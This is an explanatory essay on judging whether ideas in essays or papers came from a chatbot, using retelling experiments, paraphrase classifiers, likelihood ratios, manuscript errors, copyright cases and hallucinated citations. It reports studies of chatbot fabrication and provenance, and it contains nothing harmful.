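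Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, which makes it harder to match an idea to a saved chat. Argumentative passages, the texts most like a student essay, tended to shrink to a bare statement of conventional opinion and lose the links between their points. Some conclusions turned into their opposites. Apart from the reversals, these changes are close to what the simple model assumes, because common opinion replaces the lost idea.

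However, Bartlett reported selected examples with few numbers, and he chose the ghost story because it would puzzle English readers. A chatbot's advice about libraries is much less foreign to the people who pass it on, so it may well change less.

A mathematical result also gives a reason to expect convergence on familiar ideas. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains in which each learner infers a language from the previous learner's sentences and then produces sentences for the next. The learners start with a prior probability for each possible language, update it by Bayes's theorem and pick a language at random according to the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, in the long run, the probability that a learner picks a given language equals that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner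 heard.

Their example with two languages shows how quickly a chain forgets its beginning. Let *q*₁₂ be the probability that a learner who hears language 2 ends up speaking language 1, and *q*₂₁ the probability of the opposite switch. The long-run share of language 1 is

*q*₁₂ / (*q*₁₂ + *q*₂₁),

and each step multiplies the remaining influence of the starting language by 1 − *q*₁₂ − *q*₂₁.

The simple retelling model is a special case of the model Griffiths and Kalish applied to languages. With only two ideas, a teller switches from idea 2 to idea 1 with probability (1 − *s*) × H₁ and back with probability (1 − *s*) × H₂. The human shares H₁ and H₂ add up to 1, so the long-run share of idea 1 is H₁, and each retelling multiplies the influence of the starting idea by *s*. If tellers never switch, *s* is 1 and the chain keeps all its evidence however long it gets. People who copy down the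 tariff formula instead of trying to remember it come close to never switching.

Human chains behave much as the theorem predicts, at least in simple tasks. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which each participant learned how one quantity depended on another from the previous participant's answers. Whatever the starting relationship, it usually became a straight rising line within a few steps. Chains of non-Bayesian learners drift in a similar way, provided that both learning and reproduction are imperfect.

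### Strange details that last

People remember some strange details very well, so retelling doesn't always erase a model's most distinctive ideas and leave its ordinary ones. In another of Bartlett's experiments, people learned 80 signs that stood for words, then had to write them quickly as the words came up in a dictated story. They substantially changed about half the signs they wrote, but they often kept odd or novel details and even exaggerated them. Wagoner also mentions that one participant out of twenty could still give the names in the ghost story after ten years.

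People often recall things that violate their expectations better than things that fit them, which *Memory for Expectation-Violating Concepts* calls the distinctiveness effect. The effect seems to have a limit. *Counterintuitive Pseudoscience Propagates by Exploiting the Mind's Communication Evaluation Mechanisms* gives the example of a ghost, which is easy to remember because it passes through walls but otherwise thinks and wants things like a person. People would probably forget a ghost that knew nothing and could never affect the world, because it would give them little to reason about.

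Lending tools looks like the memorable kind of idea because it breaks only one expectation about libraries. People still borrow things and bring them back. The convoluted proof from the Brown University exam seems much less likely to survive retelling.

Other features besides strangeness help material last through retelling. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) describe an experiment in which urban legends with information relevant to survival lasted better than comparison material. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, an overview of such experiments, reports that retelling preserves negative information better than positive, social better than non-social, and details that fit a stereotype better than those that don't. The stereotype effect supports Bartlett's picture, while the distinctiveness effect works against it, and which matters more probably depends on the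 idea.

Suppose tool lending survives each retelling with probability 0.9, while every other library suggestion survives with probability 0.7. After five retellings, the ratio for tool lending is about 33 instead of 18. If tool lending survives with probability only 0.3, the ratio falls to about 1.6. An idea that survives retelling more often also becomes more common in chains that began with people. At 0.9, the share of those chains that end in tool lending rises from 0.2% to almost 0.4%, which keeps the ratio from rising further.

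People may also remember that something was surprising and forget what it was. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* found that retold stories stayed about as surprising as the originals even when the facts changed. *Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings*, by Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke, suggests the same is true of how happy or sad a story is, based on 19,086 retellings by 12,840 people. Someone who remembers only that the library suggestion was odd might pass on a different odd suggestion, which would mislead a teacher who took it for the chatbot's.

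### When a chatbot does the retelling

People now often ask a chatbot to summarise or rephrase a text before they pass it on. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) had 116 short stories by online participants retold three times in a row, by different people in one chain and by separate ChatGPT accounts in another. In every human retelling, 55–60% of the concepts were new. ChatGPT shortened the story sharply in the first retelling and changed little after that.

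One story was about a lonely old man whose wife is often away looking after a grandchild. He tries to talk politics with his neighbours, who pretend to be busy. All three ChatGPT versions kept the lonely man, though they took the neighbours' excuse as true. By the third human version, the wife was avoiding her husband because the couple fought about politics, and the neighbours were no longer in the story.

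The comparison suggests that a chatbot usually preserves more of an idea than a person recalling it does, although the ChatGPT version was old. The comparison doesn't show that *s* is about 0.4 for people, because the count covers all the concepts in a story, and a teller can replace half of them while keeping the main point.

What replaces a lost idea matters too. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* found that when models repeatedly turned images into text and text into images, the results drifted towards generic motifs. The authors compare this with Bartlett's chains. So suppose a chatbot replaces lost ideas with draws from its own shares, M(*y*), instead of the human ones. Chains that began with the model keep the model's shares, while chains that began with people drift towards them, and the ratio becomes

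Lₖ(*y*) = L(*y*) / (*s*^*k* + (1 − *s*^*k*) × L(*y*)).

This is the formula for a contaminated human sample, with *e* = 1 − *s*^*k*. With *s* = 0.7 and five retellings by a model, the ratio for lending tools drops from 100 to 1.2, compared with 18 when people do the retelling. Free parking is evidence against a model source, and it still counts about 4 to 1 after model retelling, compared with less than 1.2 to 1 after human retelling. Each kind of retelling therefore mostly preserves the signs of the other kind of source. A chatbot that rarely loses an idea would weaken the evidence much less than these figures suggest.

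### Five stages of paraphrase

Shahriar and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a research idea's origin can still be detected after rewording. They collected 846 computer-science papers from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so the ideas in them came from people. Language models extracted the research problem from the first two pages of each paper and proposed their own solution to it. Models then summarised the human and model solutions in three paragraphs each, and reworded the summaries in four further stages. The rewordings were general paraphrases, brief summaries, detailed technical versions and simplified versions for non-experts.

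The researchers trained classifiers to tell human from model ideas at each stage. The best classifier, which saw the research problem as well as the idea, was very accurate at first but became less accurate at later stages. The ratios below assume it was equally accurate on both kinds of idea, and the probabilities use a 20% prior.

| Stage | F1 score | Likelihood ratio of a "model" verdict | Probability of a model source |
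|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3 | 12 | 75% |
| 2 | 83.4 | 5.0 | 56% |
| 3 | 70.9 | 2.4 | 38% |
| 4 | 65.1 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 5 | 63.2 | 1.7 | 30% |

Guessing would score about 50. Shahriar and colleagues report an average fall of 25.4% across classifiers, which matches their scores if it means F1 points rather than a relative decline. The best classifier's margin over guessing shrank from 42.3 points to 13.2, losing about a quarter of what remained at each stage. That resembles an *s* of 0.75, but it measures how much survived of all the features the classifier was using, and those included wording.

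Even a simple classifier based on word choice scored 77% on the first summaries, where words such as "adaptive", "dynamically" and "hybrid" pointed to a model. Some of these words describe the idea itself. A "hybrid" method combines approaches, which fits the models' tendency toward synthesis in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. "Transformer" was another marker, but transformers are a neural-network design introduced in 2017, so a recent model would naturally propose one for a problem that researchers in 2017 had tackled with older tools. The classifier may partly have been separating old ideas from new ones.

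The instructions also told the models not to add, remove or alter any idea. If they obeyed, every idea survived all five stages, and the scores fell because the classifiers depended on wording. If the models dropped details, as a brief summary almost has to, the scores fell partly because evidence was lost. One of the researchers checked 1% of the texts for consistency, but the scores can't separate the two explanations. Wording may not explain the whole fall, since Sun and colleagues' classifiers lost little after one paraphrase and the *StoryScope* classifier lost little after style edits.

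The simplified versions were the hardest to classify, scoring about 3 points below the overall average of 64.5. The difference is small, but there is a good reason to expect one. One of the papers proposed building programming exercises by cutting small pieces out of real competition programs and using their existing tests. For the same problem, the model proposed gathering C++ projects from sites such as GitHub and having experts review the tasks. Explained to a non-expert, both could easily become "collect real programs instead of making up artificial ones", and a reader couldn't tell from that sentence which idea was the model's.

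Giving the classifiers the research problem along with the idea helped them slightly, by 0.7 to 3 points. This is what one would expect if ideas are typical of a source only relative to a question. It also means that a retold idea loses some of its value as evidence when nobody remembers the original question.

### Have people retold a model's ideas?

Models did all the rewording in the paraphrase experiment. In the studies by Bartlett and by Breithaupt and colleagues, people retold texts that people had written. A search of recent preprints found no experiment in which people retold a model's ideas from memory, though one may have appeared elsewhere.

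Some studies come close. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), people and GPT-4o reworked each other's stories over 25 rounds, but the instructions asked them to elaborate creatively and add their own ideas. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) had people and models share the planning, writing, reviewing and revising of stories, again with the aim of making them as creative as possible. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read texts that had passed through 100 rounds of AI retelling but did not retell them. The computer scientists in the study by Rajendhran and colleagues did retell a model's stories, but from written outlines, so they didn't need to remember anything.

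The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Half the chains would start with a chatbot's answer to the library question and half with an unaided person's, and each participant would retell the answer from memory without knowing where it came from. Counting the suggestions at every step would show how well each one survives and what people replace it with. The experiment would need many participants because tool lending would rarely reach the end of a chain. With the shares and survival rate assumed here, it would be the final suggestion in about seven of 200 five-person chains that started with a chatbot's answer, and probably in none of 200 that started with a person's.

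## When a rare detail points to one particular output

Suppose a student asks a chatbot the library question and posts the answer in the class group chat. The teacher later sees the post and notices one of its suggestions in another student's essay. The teacher already knows that a chatbot can produce the suggestion, and wants to know whether the second student took it from that post.

Let *c* be the probability that someone who reads the answer adopts idea *y* from it. Readers who don't adopt it write whatever they would have written anyway, so a reader gives the idea with probability *c* + (1 − *c*) × H(*y*). An unaided student who never saw the answer gives it with probability H(*y*). The likelihood ratio for having read the answer is therefore

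*c*/H(*y*) + (1 − *c*).

The model share doesn't appear in this formula because the answer already exists, fixed like a surname in record linkage. If *c* is 0.2, the ratio is about 1.5 for an idea that 30% of students have and about 200 for one that 0.1% have. The ratio rises as the idea gets rarer among people, even if the chatbot would rarely give it again.

Someone who has read the answer may still have thought of an idea in it independently. With these figures, 44% of readers would write about longer opening hours, including 20% who would get the idea from the answer and 24% who would have thought of it themselves. But among readers who propose paying people to borrow, more than 99% would have got the idea from the answer.

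The adoption rate probably differs between ideas too. A student who would repeat a sensible suggestion may be too embarrassed to repeat a silly one. If only 2% of readers would put the idea of paying borrowers in an essay, the ratio drops from about 200 to 21.

### This conversation or another one?

The second student might admit to using the chatbot but say that the suggestion came from a separate conversation. Someone who read a different answer to the same question gives idea *y* with probability *c* × M(*y*) + (1 − *c*) × H(*y*), because that answer contains the idea only with probability M(*y*). The ratio for the posted answer against another answer is

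[*c* + (1 − *c*) × H(*y*)] / [*c* × M(*y*) + (1 − *c*) × H(*y*)].

The table applies both formulas to the invented library figures, with *c* at 0.2. Each row assumes that the posted answer contained the suggestion.

| Suggestion | Model share | Human share | Posted answer against no help | Posted answer against another chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open for longer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
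| Lend tools as well as books | 0.20 | 0.002 | 101 | 4.8 |
| Pay people to borrow | 0.001 | 0.001 | 201 | 201 |
| Provide free parking | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Lending tools was the best evidence in the original example that a chatbot was involved, but it is weak evidence of which conversation the student read, because one in five of the chatbot's answers contains it. Paying people to borrow was no evidence of whether the source was a chatbot or a person, but it is the strongest evidence in the table of which conversation the student read, because it is rare both among people and in the chatbot's answers. The original claim about odd outputs is right for this second question.

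The second ratio holds only if the two conversations have nothing in common except the question. If both students told the chatbot that their town had high unemployment, it might suggest paying borrowers in 5% of its answers instead of 0.1%. The ratio would then fall from 201 to about 19.

### Errors that scribes share

Editors of ancient and medieval texts long ago developed a version of this rule to work out how surviving hand-copied manuscripts are related. Two manuscripts that agree on the correct wording may both preserve what the author wrote. If they agree on a wrong wording, the most likely explanation is often that both descend from a copy that already contained the mistake.

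The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example with three manuscripts, N, T and S. N has *omnia existentia* ("all existing things"), while T and S have *divina existentia* ("divine existing things"). If the author wrote "all", T and S probably share an ancestor in which a scribe had written "divine". The classicist Paul Maas called such mistakes *Leitfehler*, or indicative errors. He explains in a passage reproduced in the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing's *error (indicative)* that he modelled the word on the German for index fossils, which geologists use to recognise periods of the earth's history.

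Mistakes are so useful because people often reach the same correct answer but rarely have a reason to make the same mistake. In an earlier example, 90% of students answered a question correctly and the rest spread their errors evenly over 20 mistakes, so each mistake had a human share of 0.5%. With *c* at 0.2, the formula for one particular output gives a ratio of 1.02 for a correct answer that matches a saved chatbot answer, and about 41 for a matching mistake.

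A shared error is weaker evidence when the error is common, though. If 30% of people thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, the ratio for finding that mistake in both an essay and a chatbot's answer would be only 1.5. Editors have the same difficulty with slips that any tired scribe might make, such as skipping from one word to the same word a line below. Under the University of Helsinki's definition, editors can use an error to group manuscripts only if scribes are very unlikely to have made it independently. This is hard to judge in practice, according to the companion entry, *Error, indicative or significant*.

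A shared error also doesn't show who copied whom. T's scribe may have copied S, S's scribe may have copied T, or both may have copied a lost manuscript. To narrow it down, editors look for a mistake that one manuscript has and the other lacks. If S has a mistake that T's scribe could not have corrected by guessing, and T has the correct wording, then T probably does not descend from S. This test is much weaker for a student essay, because a student can look up a chatbot's mistake and correct it.

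Scribes sometimes consulted two manuscripts at once, which editors call contamination. The copy inherits errors from both and fits no simple family tree. Maas thought contamination had no remedy. Students likewise consult several sources for nearly every essay. If an essay and a chatbot's answer share a strange error, the error in both may come from the same web page.

### Similar songs and the question of access

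Copyright courts also have to separate copying from coincidence, because someone who independently writes the same tune has not infringed. In 1975 Ronald Selle wrote "Let It End". According to CaseBriefsCo's *Selle v. Gibb*, he played it two or three times around Chicago with a small band and sent it to eleven recording and publishing companies. Eight returned it and three never replied. In 1978 he heard the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", thought he recognised his own music and sued.

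In *Selle v. Gibb*, a jury found for Selle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the appeals court agreed (Cudahy, 1984). Selle could only speculate about how the Bee Gees might have heard his song, and his own expert would not say that only copying could explain the resemblance.

*Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism* describes two ways to prove that a song was copied. A plaintiff can show that the defendant had access to the plaintiff's song and that the two songs are substantially similar. Without proof of access, the plaintiff must show a "striking similarity", from which a jury may infer access. In law, a similarity is striking only if it can't be explained by coincidence, independent creation or a common source, which leaves copying as the only explanation.

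Evidence of access raises the prior, and the resemblance supplies the likelihood ratio. If the chance that the Bee Gees had heard "Let It End" was one in 10,000, a resemblance with a ratio of 200 would raise it to only 2%. The ratio would have to be about 10,000 to make access as likely as not. For a student who belongs to the group chat where someone posted the chatbot's answer, the prior might be 20%, and the same ratio of 200 would raise it to 98%.

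The Eleventh Circuit (1986) applied Selle's standard to another dispute over a song. The plaintiff's expert had testified only that an average listener would think the two songs were the same. The court held that this testimony could not replace proof of access. A listener can judge how alike two songs sound, but not how many other songs share the features that make them alike.

When two popular songs share a phrase, a common source is a serious possibility. Two composers who know the same older songs may reuse the same phrase without hearing each other's work. An investigator who compares only the two disputed songs will miss the older source, just as a teacher who compares only an essay and a chatbot's answer will miss the textbook that both drew on.

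### Entries that someone invented

Publishers have sometimes put rare errors into their own work on purpose, such as fake streets on maps and fake people in directories. A competitor who copies the work will reproduce these errors unless they check every entry.

Rural Telephone Service, a company in Kansas, planted fictitious entries in its telephone directory to detect copying. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co*, Feist Publications wanted Rural's listings for a directory covering 11 telephone service areas. Rural refused to license them, and Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones.

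The other 1,305 matches would have been poor evidence on their own, because anyone who went door to door asking residents for their names and numbers would have produced the same listings. Nobody could have obtained the four fictitious entries that way, so the share of people who would have produced them independently was practically zero.

An invented entry is excellent evidence of where information began, but it can't show how many times the information was copied along the way. If Feist had bought a list from a third company that had copied Rural, the same four entries would have appeared in its directory. Rural had proof of copying and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed them in 1991 because copyright doesn't protect facts such as names and telephone numbers, and Rural's alphabetical list of them was not original enough to be protected.

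*Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources* describes a Newfoundland and Labrador education report that cites a 2008 National Film Board film, "Schoolyard Games", which the board says does not exist. The exact reference reportedly appears in a University of Victoria style guide, which warns on its first page that many of its examples are fictitious. Coincidence is hardly credible, so the guide is almost certainly the original source. But the reference doesn't show whether AI was used, because someone may have copied it directly from the guide, or a chatbot that had learned from the guide may have supplied it.

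Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted a fake eye condition online to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how, in early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two research reports about "bixonimania", supposedly caused by screens. One report stated that the whole paper was made up. By April 2024, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were presenting the condition as real, sometimes to users who had only described symptoms.

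Some scientists also cited the fake reports. They may have heard of the condition from a chatbot, or found the reports themselves and cited them without reading them. As an invented entry becomes famous, it loses its value as a marker. Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page, so a student who mentions it may have read about the hoax.

### An article that nobody wrote

Chatbots also invent things without anyone planting them, and made-up references have spread widely into human texts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The proportion they couldn't match to any known work was roughly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. They estimate from the excess over the earlier rate that four large archives took in 146,932 invented references in 2025. Peer review catches few of them. In the preprints they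 followed from the biology archive bioRxiv, 85.3% of the invented references were still there in the published versions.

Most invented references seem to be rare outputs. *GhostCite* (2026) repeatedly asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for references on the same computer-science topics. GPT-5 gave about 49 different titles per 100 real references and about 96 per 100 invented ones. Even DeepSeek, whose inventions recurred most, gave about 77 different titles per 100. If two essays share an invented reference of this kind, separate conversations with the same model are an unlikely explanation.

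But a few inventions come up often. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) describes one. In December 2025 Ben Williamson, who edits an education journal, received a manuscript that cited a 2021 article of his that he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". A web search turned up the same title with a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, and a different year and journal, but that article did not exist either.

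*How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, a study listed by Digital Humanities Now, concludes that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Williamson writes about education, governance and datafication, so a model asked for his work on those subjects could plausibly produce that title. The study drew on 137 papers and found duplication in nearly 30% of cases. It also examined ten AI-written essays on a related topic, and one contained an exact match for the most common version.

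The title alone is therefore good evidence that a model was involved at some point, because hardly anyone would invent the same article unaided, but only weak evidence that one paper took the reference from another, because separate chatbot conversations can produce it. A match in the journal, volume and page numbers would be better evidence of a link between the papers, though not conclusive, since one of the ten essays matched exactly. If a chatbot could search the web, it is also unclear whether it invented the reference again or copied it from a paper that already cited it.

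An author can also pick up a false reference without using a chatbot. *GhostCite* found 16 conference papers that gave the same wrong title for an article about a method called AugMix. The error probably came from OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, whose "cite" button returned the wrong title. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar and a title cut off halfway in Semantic Scholar, another search engine for research. In the survey that accompanied *GhostCite*, 41.5% of 94 researchers said they pasted in reference data without checking it. So two authors who share a false reference may have copied it from the same database.

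### Matches found by searching

The teacher in the opening example had one saved answer to compare with the essay. A search through many stored answers is much more likely to find a match by accident. If an unrelated answer contains the idea with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* unrelated answers does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

which is about *N* × *p* when that product is small. The chatbot suggests paying people to borrow once in 1,000 answers. Among 100 stored answers to the library question, the chance of an accidental match is already 9.5%. Among 5,000 it is more than 99%, and the teacher should expect about five matches even if the student never saw any of them.

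Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 20% chance that the student read one of those 5,000 answers and has no reason to suspect any one more than another. Each answer starts with a probability of 0.004%. If the essay proposes paying borrowers, each of the five matching answers rises to about 0.8%, and the five together to about 4%. A teacher who had suspected a single answer from the start, with the same 20% prior, would have reached 98%. The match raises the odds on each matching answer about two-hundredfold in both cases, but the single suspected answer started at 20% instead of 0.004%.

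Checking more ideas also makes accidental matches more likely. An essay with 20 ideas gives each stored answer 20 chances to match, and a loose standard for what counts as the same idea raises *p* for all of them. Requiring several details to match makes accidental matches less likely. Three independent details that each occur in one answer in 1,000 would occur together in one in a billion, so ten million stored answers would produce an accidental match only about 1% of the time. But details from the same conversation are seldom independent, so the real figure could be much higher.

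*GhostCite* shows how quickly small error rates add up, although its software looked for references with no match. The software checked about 2.2 million references from conference papers and flagged 2,530 as suspicious. People spent a month checking these by hand and found that 1,301 were real. The software had wrongly flagged only about 0.06% of the references it checked, but those mistakes made up more than half of its flags.

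A match found by searching becomes convincing when something else connects the student to that particular answer. If one of the five matching conversations took place in the student's own account on the night before the deadline, it has a far higher prior probability of being the source than the other four. Such evidence serves the same purpose as evidence of access in a copyright case.

Teachers and editors can rarely search stored conversations, because the records are usually private and users can often delete them. Outsiders mostly depend on luck, as with the photographs of the prime minister's aide on the train. Asking the chatbot the same question again, as the Minnesota graders did, produces a new answer, not the one the student read.

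The details that would best identify a conversation, such as names and numbers, are easily lost in retelling. If the student used the chatbot directly, a dated chat history can show whether the detail was in the chatbot's answer before it was in the essay. A student may have no such record because they never used a chatbot or because they deleted it.
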